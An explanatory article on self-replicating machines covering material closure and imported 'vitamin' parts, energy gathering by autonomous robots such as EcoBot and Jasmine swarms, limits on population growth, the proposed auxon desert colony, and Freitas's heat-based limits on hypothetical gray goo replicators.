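*Vitamin parts* are the components that a self-replicating machine cannot make and must get from outside. The name comes from nutrition. Freitas and Merkle point out that people reproduce themselves but have to take in vitamin C, which most other vertebrates can make. The NASA study's examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to manufacture.

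The balls in a ball bearing must be hard, smooth and almost identical in size, or a few of them will carry most of the load and wear out. To make them, a factory needs hardened steel, abrasives harder than the steel, and instruments that can detect very small errors. An electric motor usually needs bearings too, along with insulated wire, magnetic material and a narrow, even gap between the moving and fixed parts. No single shaping process can easily handle such different materials. Yet a self-replicating factory needs many motors, because they drive almost everything that moves in it.

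Chips are harder still, because their features are far too small for ordinary machine tools and a speck of dust can ruin them. Making them takes extremely pure silicon, clean rooms and a long series of processes, each with its own equipment. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's observation that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips, and they put the ratio of equipment to product at about 35,000 to 1. Chips are therefore the most obvious thing to import, since a light package from Earth saves the factory from copying an entire industry.

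Freitas and Merkle argue that this problem applies to large machines and would largely disappear for machines that build with individual molecules. They cite a design by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for a tiny manipulator arm made of about 4 million atoms in roughly 50 parts. Nobody has built the arm, so it does not yet solve the chip problem.

The NASA study considered a modest alternative to a complete lunar factory, a machine shop in which mobile robots would operate the tools and make most of their own components. Its planners thought it "practically inevitable" that the robots' chips and memory would have to come from elsewhere. Even if the shop could copy all its lathes, it would also need outside supplies of abrasives, power and steel stock.

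### What closure measures

A machine has full closure if it can supply everything it needs to copy itself. The NASA study distinguishes three kinds:

- *Matter closure* means that the machine can obtain all the necessary materials and turn them into all the necessary parts.
- *Energy closure* means that it can gather enough energy, in the right forms, to power the work.
- *Information closure* means that it can direct the whole process without instructions from outside.

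A machine can have one kind of closure without the others. A lunar factory that made all of its own parts while people on Earth steered its robots would have matter closure but not information closure. A machine with full closure still takes in sunlight and soil, but it can collect and use them without help.

A factory that can make every type of part may still fail to make enough of them, or may make them so slowly that its tools wear out first. The NASA team therefore proposed checking a design repeatedly and adding a machine to fill each gap. Each new machine has its own parts, which may create further gaps.

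Whether this process ever ends depends on how many new kinds of part each addition requires. Suppose a first design contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind calls, on average, for *r* further kinds that are not yet on the list. Those kinds call for others at the same rate, and the total is

1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − *r*), provided that *r* is less than 1

If *r* is 0.5, the list stops at 2,000 kinds. If *r* is 0.9, it stops at 10,000, and if *r* is 1 or more, it never ends. In practice *r* should fall as the list grows, because the same lathe can make parts for many machines. The NASA study reports that two engineers, Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, used this to argue that a finite set of machines can make every kind of part those machines contain, because the number of kinds is finite and one machine can make many of them.

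Existing industry also shows that full closure is possible. Friedman pointed out that the factories of the United States, taken together, can produce more factories. Some critics object that this system includes people, who have to reproduce too. Freitas and Merkle reply that a manufacturing system that makes all of its own structure replicates itself whether people or computers control it. That is a fair answer on matter closure, but it leaves people supplying much of the information. Full closure at the scale of a national economy also does not show whether it is possible in 100 tonnes, and the NASA study acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

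Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without supervision, as an example of information closure. They note that the description of a self-replicating system is often shorter than a million bits. But a virus runs on a computer that somebody else built. A factory that runs a mine and a foundry needs far more information. The NASA planners estimated that theirs would need about 272 billion bits of memory, including some 100 billion for a map of the site.

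### Why 96% closure can be misleading

A common measure of matter closure is the share of its own mass that a machine can make. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that 90–96% was attainable, which would leave 4–10% as vitamin parts. Those figures came from particular production systems that did not replicate, so they are not estimates of the NASA factory's closure.

At 96% closure, people have to ship only 4% of the mass they would otherwise send, but the machine may still be far from independent. The 96% may consist of beams, floors, casings and wire, while the missing 4% contains every chip, sensor and motor controller. To make those parts itself, the machine might need a chip plant much larger than the rest of the factory.

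Even a small share of imported parts can limit growth. Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 96% closure, meaning it can make 96% of its own mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of imported "vitamin" parts. Each factory can build one copy a year, and Earth sends 40 tonnes of vitamin parts a year. One factory becomes two after the first year, then four, eight and sixteen over the next three. In the fourth year, eight factories build eight copies and use 32 tonnes of imports. In the fifth year, sixteen factories could build sixteen copies, but they would need 64 tonnes, and that year's 40 tonnes is enough for only ten.

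From then on, ten new factories appear each year, however many are available to build them. Growth has become linear instead of exponential, and after ten years there are 76 factories instead of 1,024. In general,

greatest number of new factories per year = yearly imports ÷ [factory mass × (1 − closure)]

Raising closure to 99% increases the limit from ten new factories a year to forty, but growth is still linear once it reaches that limit. To keep doubling, the factories need either full closure or a supply of imports that doubles with them. Some designers want to keep the factories dependent on imports as a safeguard.

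Ellery (2025) has since suggested a different measure in *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines*, using ratios of physical output to input, by analogy with the return on an investment. Unlike the mass share, these ratios take into account the equipment needed to make a product. A process that takes tonnes of equipment to make grams of product is a poor investment for a machine that must also copy the equipment, even if the product is a tiny part of the machine's mass.

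### Four attempts at a solution

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would gather raw materials from their surroundings, build copies of themselves and be harvested like a crop. He recognised that the choice of materials would shape the whole design. In a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle, he advised engineers to keep the list of materials "as short as possible" and the manufacturing processes as simple as possible. He did not work out a list and a factory to match.

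The NASA study went much further. Its seed, the first factory that people would send, would weigh 100 tonnes. After landing, it would take a year to unpack and set itself up as a disc 120 m across, and then make 100 tonnes of its own components a year. The planners chose the seed's mass and its copying time of one year before they had a detailed design. They picked 100 tonnes partly because it was roughly the combined lunar payload of four Apollo missions, and they assumed the copying time on similar grounds.

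The planners' estimates for the separate systems added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. They took this as tentative support for their figure of 100 tonnes, but the range is wide. A factory that produces 100 tonnes a year would take about seven and a half months to copy itself if it weighed 63 tonnes, and about a year and a half if it weighed 146. The total also excludes 3 tonnes that the planners listed separately for electronics production. They described their numbers as crude estimates and the design as a proof of principle.

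RepRap printers are a much smaller attempt, but people have built them. A RepRap is a 3D printer that melts plastic and lays it down in thin layers, and it can print some of the plastic parts for another RepRap. Ellery calls it the most significant attempt so far at a machine that manufactures its own parts instead of just assembling them. It still covers only a small part of phase C, because it needs refined plastic, doesn't make its motors or electronics, and relies on a person to put the new printer together. Counting the printed parts would therefore overstate how close it comes to closure.

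Ellery's design for the Moon tries to extend that kind of printing to the difficult parts. He aims for a machine of about 10 tonnes, a tenth the mass of the NASA seed, and estimates that it could copy itself in three to six months. He calls that estimate conservative because a 1-megawatt supply could extract 10 tonnes of aluminium in about 40 days. But that calculation covers only the energy for refining, and doesn't show that the machine could shape, assemble and inspect its parts in the remaining time.

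His list contains about two dozen materials, chosen to cover every function a robot needs. Iron, aluminium and titanium carry loads, glass and ceramics insulate, and alloys of iron with silicon, nickel or cobalt form the magnetic parts. Silicone replaces most plastics and oils because it needs less carbon. Salt would have to come from Earth, since the Moon has little sodium or chlorine, but the machine would recycle it.

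Ellery has concentrated on motors and computing, because every robot needs both. His group has worked on 3D-printing electric motors from basic materials. For computing he proposes vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors, which the machine could make from nickel, tungsten, glass and a special alloy. The tubes are bulky and slow, but making them doesn't require a chip plant.

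For storage he suggests magnetic core memory, in which each small magnetic ring holds one bit. One set of rings could magnetise another, so the machine could copy its own instructions, which the robots built from modules cannot do. But even if each ring weighed only a tenth of a milligram, the 272 billion bits in the NASA estimate would take 27 tonnes of rings, nearly three times the mass of Ellery's entire machine. The NASA planners thought that they had probably overestimated their needs, and a smaller factory might manage with much less memory. Still, replacing chips with parts that are easier to make could leave the machine too heavy.

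### Designing a machine that is easier to copy

The NASA study worked out how much a short list of materials helps. For each element, it calculated how much soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of product:

soil needed = share of the element in the product ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

Suppose a machine is 30% aluminium and 1% copper. Lunar soil contains 6.8% aluminium but only 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the study's assumed recovery rate from refining is 93% for each element. The aluminium then requires 0.30 ÷ (0.068 × 0.93), or about 4.7 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. The copper requires about 747 kg, even though the machine contains only one-thirtieth as much copper as aluminium. Replacing copper wire with aluminium wire removes almost all of that digging.

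The study compared three possible lists of elements. It assumed that the factory would extract every element from the same soil in turn, so the hardest one to obtain determines the total amount of soil needed.

| Basis for the list | Elements | Soil per kg of product | Soil for a 100-tonne factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NASA factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |
| Average American use of non-fuel materials, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tonnes |
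| American industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tonnes |

In all three cases, the factory could obtain more than 90% of its mass from 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. Nearly all the digging was for the last few per cent. The team concluded that a designer could either import the rare elements or avoid using them. These figures cover only the supply of elements, and the factory would still have to make parts from them, such as chips from silicon.

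Using few types of part helps in a similar way. If one motor can drive the digger, the furnace door and the assembly arm, the factory needs the tools and instructions to make only one motor. A standard motor will be too strong for some jobs and too weak for others, but Ellery accepts this and reuses the same technologies wherever he can. He uses 3D printing for most of the construction, so a new part often needs new instructions but no new machine.

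Loose tolerances matter because a machine cannot copy a part that must be more accurate than its tools can make it. If a lathe needs bearings accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre but can cut only to two hundredths, it cannot make the bearings for another lathe like itself. An engineer can either improve the cutting, which may require more machinery, or redesign the lathe to run on less accurate bearings. The NASA plan uses the second approach where possible, casting most parts roughly and using the laser only for the few that need a close fit.

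Scrap and waste can supply materials that would otherwise run short. In Ellery's scheme, hydrochloric acid breaks down anorthite, a common lunar mineral, into silica, an aluminium compound and calcium chloride. The silica becomes glass, and the calcium chloride is the salt that the FFC process needs. Heating the aluminium compound recovers some of the acid and leaves a material that the FFC process can turn into aluminium. The machine can also melt down broken parts, which takes energy but saves mining and sorting fresh soil.

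## How can such a machine get its energy?

Every step from digging soil to inspecting a finished part takes energy, and a machine that lives off its surroundings has to gather that energy itself. It needs energy for three separate jobs:

- *Running the body.* The sensors, controller and motors use power, and so do repairs.
- *Getting more energy.* The machine has to find a source, reach it, collect from it and sometimes get rid of waste.
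- *Building a copy.* This covers all the mining, refining, shaping and assembly.

A machine must use energy to keep its body running and to find more energy, or it will stop. It can build a copy only with the energy left over.

People supplied the energy for the electromechanical robots that have assembled copies of themselves, either by charging their batteries beforehand, as in the robot metabolism experiments, or by powering them as they worked. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) sets a stricter standard, counting a robot as energetically autonomous only if its tasks take more energy in total than it had at the start.

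### When to stop working and refuel

A robot that cannot gather energy while it works has to alternate between working and gathering energy. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, called this alternation a basic cycle. To stay viable, a robot has to repeat the cycle without running so low on energy or any other vital resource that it cannot recover.

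In *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) describe a rule that McFarland and Spier proposed for a robot with two needs. The rule uses the deficit (how much of a resource the robot lacks) and the cue (how strongly the robot senses a supply of it). Suppose a robot lacks 60% of its fuel and 30% of its water, and rates the cues at 0.2 for a distant fuel source and 0.9 for a nearby puddle. If the rule multiplies deficit by cue, fuel scores 0.12 and water 0.27, so the robot drinks first. Wawerla and Vaughan object that a robot following such a rule only reacts to the present moment and cannot plan ahead, and that the rule leaves out what the robot loses by switching from one activity to another.

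Their own model has a robot that travels between a charger and a work site and earns a reward for every second of work. The reward loses value as time passes, so work done now is worth more than the same work done later. The robot should therefore keep working until it has just enough energy to get back:

energy left when work stops = travel time × power used while travelling

Their simulated robot drew 2 amperes while driving and took about 85 seconds to reach the charger. It should therefore leave its work and head for the charger when 170 ampere-seconds remain, which is less than 2% of its battery. That reserve has no margin for delay. Travel time varied by up to six seconds even in the simulation, and on real ground an obstacle or an occupied charger could delay the robot much longer, so a real robot would need a larger reserve.

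If work loses its value quickly enough, or the charger is far enough away, the robot's best choice in the model is to work until its battery is empty and never go back to recharge. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest this could make sense in a rescue mission. It could also make sense for a self-replicating machine that could use its last energy to complete a copy, since the copy could carry on after the parent stopped.

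A robot does not always do best by filling its battery before it starts work. In one set of simulations, the robot charged at 2 amperes, used 4 amperes while working, and earned a reward that lost 0.03% of its value every second. For a single job, the calculated ideal charging time was about 48 minutes, although the battery would take 84 minutes to fill. A self-replicating machine has another reason not to wait, because a copy finished sooner can start building sooner.

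### Sunlight

A solar-powered machine can often gather energy while it works and does not have to hunt for its source, but it may have to work slowly. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* notes that the solar-powered rover Opportunity, which landed on Mars in 2004, took years to cover 30 km, whereas the crew of Apollo 17 covered more than 34 km on the Moon in three days. Limited power was not the only reason the rover was slow. *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (2016) also lists robots that use wind, tides or underwater temperature differences.

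Very small machines collect a lot of light for their weight. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a swimming robot built at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan. It measures 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres, about the size of a single-celled paramecium. Its solar cells power a processor, temperature sensors and four electrodes. The electrodes create an electric field that moves the surrounding liquid, which carries the robot at 3–5 micrometres per second. Once programmed, the robot can measure temperature and move towards warmer water without further instructions.

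The robot runs on about 100 nanowatts, about 60 of which go to propulsion. Even so, its solar cells take up most of its body, according to the University of Michigan's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025). It needs at least 200 watts of light per square metre, about a fifth of full sunlight. In the experiments, the robot gathered its own energy from an LED that people provided.

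If the body has the density of silicon, it weighs about 8 micrograms and gathers about 12 watts per kilogram. Doubling every dimension would halve the power per kilogram, because the robot would have four times the area to collect light but eight times the mass to power. At a thousand times the length, or 34 cm, the same design would gather only 12 milliwatts per kilogram. Big machines can compensate by spreading out thin solar panels, but a self-replicating machine would have to manufacture those panels too.

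A machine with low average power can still move quickly if it stores energy between movements. *SunLightBots* (Lee, Torres Crespo and colleagues, 2026) describes soft robots that weigh less than a gram and have no battery or electronics. A strip of rubbery material shortens as light warms it to about 60 °C, pulling on a curved beam until the beam suddenly snaps downwards. This closes shutters over the strip, which then cools and relaxes. The beam snaps back, the shutters open, and the cycle starts again. Different versions swim, crawl and jump, and one jumped more than 20 times in a row without losing height.

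The snap delivers a peak of 89 watts per kilogram, but only for an instant. Lee and colleagues say that slow heating and cooling limit the robots' average speed. The snapping mechanism works at about 1 Sun, the strength of full sunlight, but the swimmer and the crawler operated at 1.5 Suns and the jumper needed about 1.9, all under a lamp that imitates sunlight. Outdoors, these three robots would need some way to concentrate the light.

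### Food

Animals get their energy by eating, and a group at the University of the West of England has tried to build robots that do the same. Its first attempt, SlugBot, hunted slugs, which are slow, have no hard shell, and number up to 200 per square metre in some wheat fields. The robot's 1.5 m arm let it search a wide area without spending energy on driving. A camera picked out objects that looked bright under red light, and software separated long, thin slugs from rounder stones.

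SlugBot would have carried the slugs it caught to a stationary tank, where fermentation would produce methane for a fuel cell. This would have saved the robot from hauling heavy equipment over soft ground, but limited how far it could range. The University of the West of England's *Towards True Robot Autonomy* gives the project's final status in May 2001. The prototype could detect slugs and "almost collect" them, in a laboratory test with a plastic slug. It could not navigate, and the digestion system was still a plan. Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land* reported that the team had not solved how to break down animal protein and fat. The Engineer judged that the planned system would never have produced enough energy for SlugBot to work on its own.

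The group then turned to *microbial fuel cells*, in which bacteria produce electricity directly. One compartment holds bacteria and food but no oxygen. As the bacteria break down the food, they release electrons and hydrogen ions. The electrons flow from an electrode through the robot's circuits to a second electrode, while the ions cross a membrane to reach it. There, both combine with oxygen from the air to form water.

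EcoBot-I ran on sugar water that people injected. The cells charged a bank of capacitors, which powered the motors whenever the voltage was high enough. According to the University of the West of England's *EcoBot I*, the robot moved 80 cm towards a light in 20 minutes, in short bursts. In place of oxygen it used ferricyanide, which was in effect a vitamin part, because it runs out and a robot could not easily replace it from its surroundings.

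EcoBot-II replaced the sugar with raw food and the ferricyanide with air. It weighed 780 g, and its eight fuel cells made up about 80% of that. Melhuish and colleagues measured an average output of about 20 microwatts per cell, or 160 microwatts in all. The bacteria were a mixed community from sewage sludge that can digest many kinds of food. The robot took just over six hours to cover 50 cm when fed flies, nearly eight when fed rotten peach, and more than fifteen when fed sugar. With flies as food and ferricyanide instead of air, it took a little over two hours.

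For the endurance test, the team first ran down the eight cells and then put one dead fly in each. The robot kept going for 11 days on average and covered about 2 m. It also measured the air temperature and sent the readings by radio. The flies contained about 701 joules in total (about 88 joules each), but the robot received only 9.5 joules of this, or 1.35%, as electrical energy.

Melhuish and colleagues write that EcoBot-II completed a cycle of moving, sensing and transmitting about every 14 minutes, but their table records 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every 106 minutes. The slower rate fits the measured distance of 2 m much better, since 150 moves would then average about 1.3 cm each. At either rate, the robot spent most of its time standing still while its capacitors charged. The team calls this *pulsed behaviour* and argues that doing nothing is an important option for such a robot,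 because waiting makes larger actions possible later.

People fed EcoBot-II, moistened its electrodes and added water to its cells. At the rate it used energy, one fly gave it enough to travel about 25 cm. To find its own food, it would have had to reach a fly at least every 25 cm just to replace the energy it used in travelling, without counting the energy for catching the fly.

EcoBot-III, completed in 2010, came closer to feeding itself. *EcoBot-III*, by Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, describes a robot with an artificial digestion system, designed to collect food and water from its surroundings. A stomach broke the food down, a pump sent the liquid to 48 fuel cells, and another pump expelled solid waste every 24 hours. The Engineer reports that the robot moved along a steel track in a closed arena between supplies of liquid food and water. It ran for seven days, until a pump broke.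 The energy from its food went only towards gathering more food, which left none for building. The robot therefore met two of a self-replicating machine's three energy needs, though in an arena where people had put the food within reach.

Burning plant matter releases energy much faster than feeding it to bacteria. The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) was an American military research project to build a vehicle that would gather vegetation and burn it to drive a steam engine. Robotic Technology Inc. led the project, and Cyclone Power Technologies worked on the engine. In July 2009 Cyclone announced that it had completed the first stage of an engine that runs on biomass. The project does not appear to have produced a complete vehicle that found and burned its own fuel. The companies said the robot would burn only plant matter, and reports at the time that it would eat corpses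 were wrong.

### When many robots need the same charger

A charging station supplies far more power than sludge and flies can, but robots may have to compete for it. *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (Kernbach, 2011) describes experiments with up to 50 small wheeled robots called Jasmine. Their batteries last about 75 minutes and take about 90 minutes to recharge. Each free charging slot sends a signal that robots can detect from 10–15 cm away, and a docked robot blocks the signal.

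A robot looks for a charger more urgently as its battery voltage falls. Below 3.7 volts, it may start looking if it has nothing more important to do. Below 3.2 volts, it abandons its task and has three to five minutes to find a charging slot. Below 3.05 volts, it shuts down, and only a person can revive it.

Kernbach measures the efficiency of the swarm by the share of time that robots spend on useful work:

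efficiency = working time ÷ (working time + recharging time)

For partial charges, a robot needs about as long to recharge as it spent running, so its efficiency can be at most 0.5. A lone robot reached 0.45–0.48. In the swarm, efficiency fell to 0.18 with mostly hand-written strategies and 0.33 with strategies inspired by animals. Robots crowded around the chargers and got in each other's way, and those with plenty of charge could occupy slots that others urgently needed. One remedy is for each robot to leave the charger when its battery is 80–85% full, because the last part of the charge takes longest.

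In one experiment, several robots ran out of energy near the chargers and formed a barrier across the arena. The robots on the far side could not reach the chargers and would have run out of energy too. Kernbach proposes that such robots could join into a larger body, climb over the barrier and share power through a common electrical connection. Kernbach's team tested the docking mechanism with 13 prototypes, but the paper presents the climb only as a possible solution.

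Robots can also share energy without joining together permanently. Melhuish and colleagues mention a proposal for robots to extend their range by passing energy to each other, as some social insects pass food. Wawerla and Vaughan describe work by Birk (1996) in which robots in a closed ecosystem learned to choose between recharging and fighting off competitors. Selection can also produce foraging behaviour, but programmers wrote the strategies in Kernbach's swarm.

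### How long it takes to gather the energy for one copy

None of the robots in this section copies itself, but their measured power can be used to estimate how long a self-replicating machine with a similar energy supply would take to copy itself.

Suppose a machine has mass *M* and gathers *p* watts per kilogram. Its total power is *pM*. If it can spare a share *f* of this for building, it has *fpM* watts available. A copy has the same mass, and making each kilogram takes *e* joules, so the copy needs *eM* joules. Dividing the energy needed by the power available gives the time *T*:

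*T* = *eM* ÷ (*fpM*) = *e* ÷ (*pf*)

A heavier machine needs more energy to build its copy, but it also gathers proportionally more if its power per kilogram is the same, so its mass doesn't affect how long it takes to gather that energy.

If *e* is 60 megajoules per kilogram and *f* is 0.5, a machine that gathers 10 watts per kilogram needs about 140 days, and one that gathers 1 milliwatt per kilogram needs about 3,800 years. These values of *e* and *f* are assumptions, not measurements of any self-replicating machine. The table keeps them fixed and uses power figures calculated from the experiments.

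| Machine | Energy source | Power per kilogram | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoBot-II, electrical energy received | Dead flies | 0.013 mW | About 300,000 years |
| EcoBot-II, average output of cells | Dead flies | 0.2 mW | About 19,000 years |
| Pennsylvania–Michigan microrobot | LED light | 12 W | About 116 days |
| Lone Jasmine robot | Charging station | 20 W | About 70 days |

The Jasmine figure is rough because it assumes a standard 3.7-volt battery cell and a robot weighing 17 g, based on Kernbach's estimate of 500 g for a body of 30 robots. Jasmine robots also depend on electricity that people supply. The soft robots' 89 watts per kilogram does not belong in the table because it is a momentary peak. Using it in the formula would wrongly give a copy in 16 days.

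The 116-day estimate for the microrobot is much too optimistic because the robot is essentially a microchip, which takes far more energy to make than ordinary metal parts. The robot also spends most of its power on swimming and computing, so it could not set aside half for building.

Even for metal, 60 megajoules per kilogram may be too low. Ellery estimates that a 1-megawatt supply could extract 10 tonnes of lunar aluminium in about 40 days, or about 350 megajoules per kilogram before any shaping or assembly. At that value, a machine that gathers 10 watts per kilogram would need more than two years instead of 140 days. But if Ellery's 10-tonne machine had the whole megawatt to itself, it would have 100 watts per kilogram. Using half of that for building, it could gather 350 megajoules per kilogram in about 80 days, slightly less than the three to six months he estimates for a copy.

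The share of power left for building matters as much as the total power. If running the body and finding energy use 95% of what a machine gathers, *f* drops from 0.5 to 0.05 and all the times in the table become ten times longer. A machine also has to finish its copy before it breaks down. EcoBot-III ran for seven days before its pump failed. To gather enough energy for a copy in that time, with half its power free for building, it would have needed about 200 watts per kilogram, roughly a million times what EcoBot-II's fuel cells supplied.

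## How fast could such machines multiply, and what would stop them?

A machine that can gather enough energy and material for a copy can multiply much faster than an ordinary factory can produce goods, because each copy also becomes a builder. If nothing limits growth, the population doubles once in every doubling time *T*:

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Here *N*₀ is the starting amount and *N* is the amount after time *t*. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year grows to about 105 million tonnes in 20 years (100 × 2²⁰). The result depends heavily on the doubling time, *T*. If *T* is two years, the same seed reaches about 102,000 tonnes in 20 years, roughly a thousandth as much.

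NASA was drawn to the idea by this arithmetic. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1979 workshop that considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with a 100-ton payload. Ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, but machinery that copied itself would need less than 20, and would spend most of that time copying. An ordinary factory makes about 167 tons of cells a year. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 8,192 after 13 years, and together they could make the million tons in about nine months.

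### What slows the growth

The scarcest input limits how fast the machines can multiply. If imported parts arrive at a fixed rate, growth is linear, as with the 100-tonne factories with 96% closure. A scarce element that the machines collect themselves lengthens *T* instead. If they must process 20 times as much soil to get enough of it, and digging is the slowest step, copying takes 20 times as long.

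Machines also wear out. If each machine makes *b* copies a year on average, and a share *m* of the machines fails each year, the population grows as

*N* = *N*₀ × e^((*b* − *m*)*t*)

A population that doubles every year without failures has *b* = 0.69. If machines last two years on average, *m* is 0.5, and the doubling time rises from one year to about 3.6 years. If they last less than about 17 months on average, the population shrinks. The population grows only if machines make, on average, more than one copy each before failing.

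Crowding slows growth even if every machine works perfectly. Ecologists often describe it with the logistic equation, which Freitas and Merkle apply to machines:

growth per year = *R* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

*R* is the growth rate without crowding, and *K* is the largest population the surroundings can support. While the population *N* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When *N* reaches half of *K*, each machine copies itself at half the original rate, and growth stops when *N* reaches *K*.

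The logistic equation assumes that all machines have equal access to whatever is left, but a factory surrounded by others has no free ground beside it. Freitas and Merkle cite an analysis by Taneja and Walsh of factories that stand on adjoining plots and cannot move. On square plots, the population can double for only four generations. After that, only factories near the edge have room to build, and the total after *n* copying cycles is 2*n*² − 6*n* + 8.

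The table starts with one factory and one copying cycle a year. The logistic column assumes that the surroundings can support a million factories.

| Years | No limits | Logistic growth | Fixed square plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 512,000 | 688 |
| 25 | about 33.6 million | about 971,000 | 1,108 |

After ten years, the logistic population is only one factory smaller than it would be without crowding, so early growth gives little sign of how near the limit is. The immobile factories fall behind exponential growth much sooner. If each weighs 100 tonnes, they total 68,800 tonnes after 20 years, compared with 105 million tonnes under exponential growth.

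Machines that travel can delay this limit but not escape it. If they spread in all directions at a constant speed *v*, they fill a circle of area π*v*²*t*², which grows only with the square of time. Suppose each factory needs one square kilometre and the edge advances 10 km a year. The factories can double yearly for 16 years but run out of space in the seventeenth. After 20 years, the circle has room for about 126,000 of them, while yearly doubling would have produced about a million. Machines spreading through space would fill a sphere, so their number could grow with the cube of time. People can extend the exponential phase by planting many seeds far apart, until the areas around them meet.

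### A colony in the desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-replicating colony that would live on sunlight, air and desert soil. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* traces the idea to a plan for turning carbon dioxide into a chalky solid. The plan needed more machinery than anyone could afford to buy, so Lackner and Wendt concluded that the machinery would have to build itself.

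Lackner and Wendt called their robots auxons, from the Greek *auxein*, to grow. Digger auxons would scrape an inch of soil off the desert, and transport auxons would carry it to electric ovens that extract iron, aluminium and silicon. Other auxons would shape these materials into machine parts and solar panels and assemble them. According to Freitas and Merkle, the mobile robots would be 10–30 cm in size, with about one for every 10 square metres. They would run on a grid of ceramic tracks that also supplied their electricity, and kilns 8 m long would make new track. Lackner and Wendt expected the number of auxons to double every three to six months, and each robot to last for several doublings.

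The colony would rely on the ten most common elements in desert soil, so it would not have to process much more soil than it used. Lackner and Wendt worked out a way to separate these elements with carbon at up to 2,300 °C, using only chemicals made from the same ten elements. But Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt do not specify what the auxons are made of, or how the colony would make its furnaces, heat sensors and chips. Hot hydrogen might also leak from the process and explode in the Earth's air.

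The proposed six-month doubling time would be hard to meet on solar power. Suppose desert sunlight averages 250 watts per square metre over day and night, and the panels turn 10% of it into electricity. Each square metre of panel would then yield about 390 megajoules in six months. At the 60 megajoules per kilogram assumed earlier, that is enough to build 6.6 kg of new machinery. To double in that time, the whole colony would have to weigh less than 6.6 kg per square metre of panel, including the panels, tracks, kilns and robots.

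Distance could also slow growth. Discover describes a colony of a million square kilometres, about 4% of North America. Starting from one square kilometre, it would need 20 doublings, or five to ten years at the proposed rate. In the last doubling, the edge of a circular colony would have to advance 165 km in three to six months, or about 1–2 km a day. Auxons in the middle would also have to send new parts hundreds of kilometres along the tracks. A colony grown from a single seed would therefore probably fall behind its planned doubling time long before it reached that size.

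### Could tiny replicators consume all living things?

Much smaller replicators might double in number faster. According to Freitas and Merkle, the time an organism takes to copy itself rises with about the fourth root of its body mass, so one 10,000 times lighter copies itself about ten times as fast. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined a molecular machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If raw materials didn't run out, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. He warned that tough replicators able to feed on almost anything could destroy the living world within days. This scenario became known as *gray goo*.

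Freitas (2000) made the first detailed calculation of how fast such machines could multiply, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He concentrated on replicators that eat living matter because it supplies both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock supplies very little energy. His hypothetical device has about 70 million atoms and two molecular arms of the kind Drexler designed. Each arm would place about a million atoms or molecules a second, so Freitas estimated that the device could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15–20 minutes and can digest only certain foods.

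All living matter on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. A single replicator would need about 109 doublings to produce that mass, which would take about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling.

Waste heat makes such speed unrealistic. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that chemical processes not designed to save energy release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they produce. He applied it to all 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter, not just the part that would become replicators, which gives about 5 × 10²³ joules. In Freitas's simple model of the Earth, which leaves out the greenhouse effect, a surface 4 °C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. Replicators that warm the planet by no more than 4 °C therefore need

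5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months

Faster replicators would run hotter. To keep Earth's surface below the boiling point of water, they would have to spend at least 12 days on the last doubling. Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would release enough heat to raise the average surface temperature to 27 °C after converting only 0.001% of living matter. They would then have to slow down, with about 17 doublings still to go.

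Freitas considered a 4 °C rise close to what climate monitoring would detect immediately, and thought 20 months would leave plenty of time to respond. People might not detect slower replicators from their heat, but could still find them by taking samples. Plants would also regrow while the replicators fed. Freitas estimated that the replicators would have to remove 0.4% to 10% of all living matter each year to outpace this regrowth.

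The 20-month figure depends on how much heat the process releases. If heat were counted only for the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg that ends up as replicators, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, the time would fall to under five months. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling water, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Scarce elements could lengthen the time, since the molecular machine designs Freitas examined contain 19 to 41 times as much sulphur, by weight, as living matter does. Replicators carried by the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to spread around the world from one release site, but only about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

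Peter McCluskey objects that replicators could destroy living matter without converting it. They could first cut plants and animals into pieces and leave the processes that release most of the heat until later, so the damage might be done before the planet warmed noticeably. The heat calculation therefore limits how fast replicators can turn living matter into copies of themselves, but it doesn't limit how fast they can kill plants and animals.

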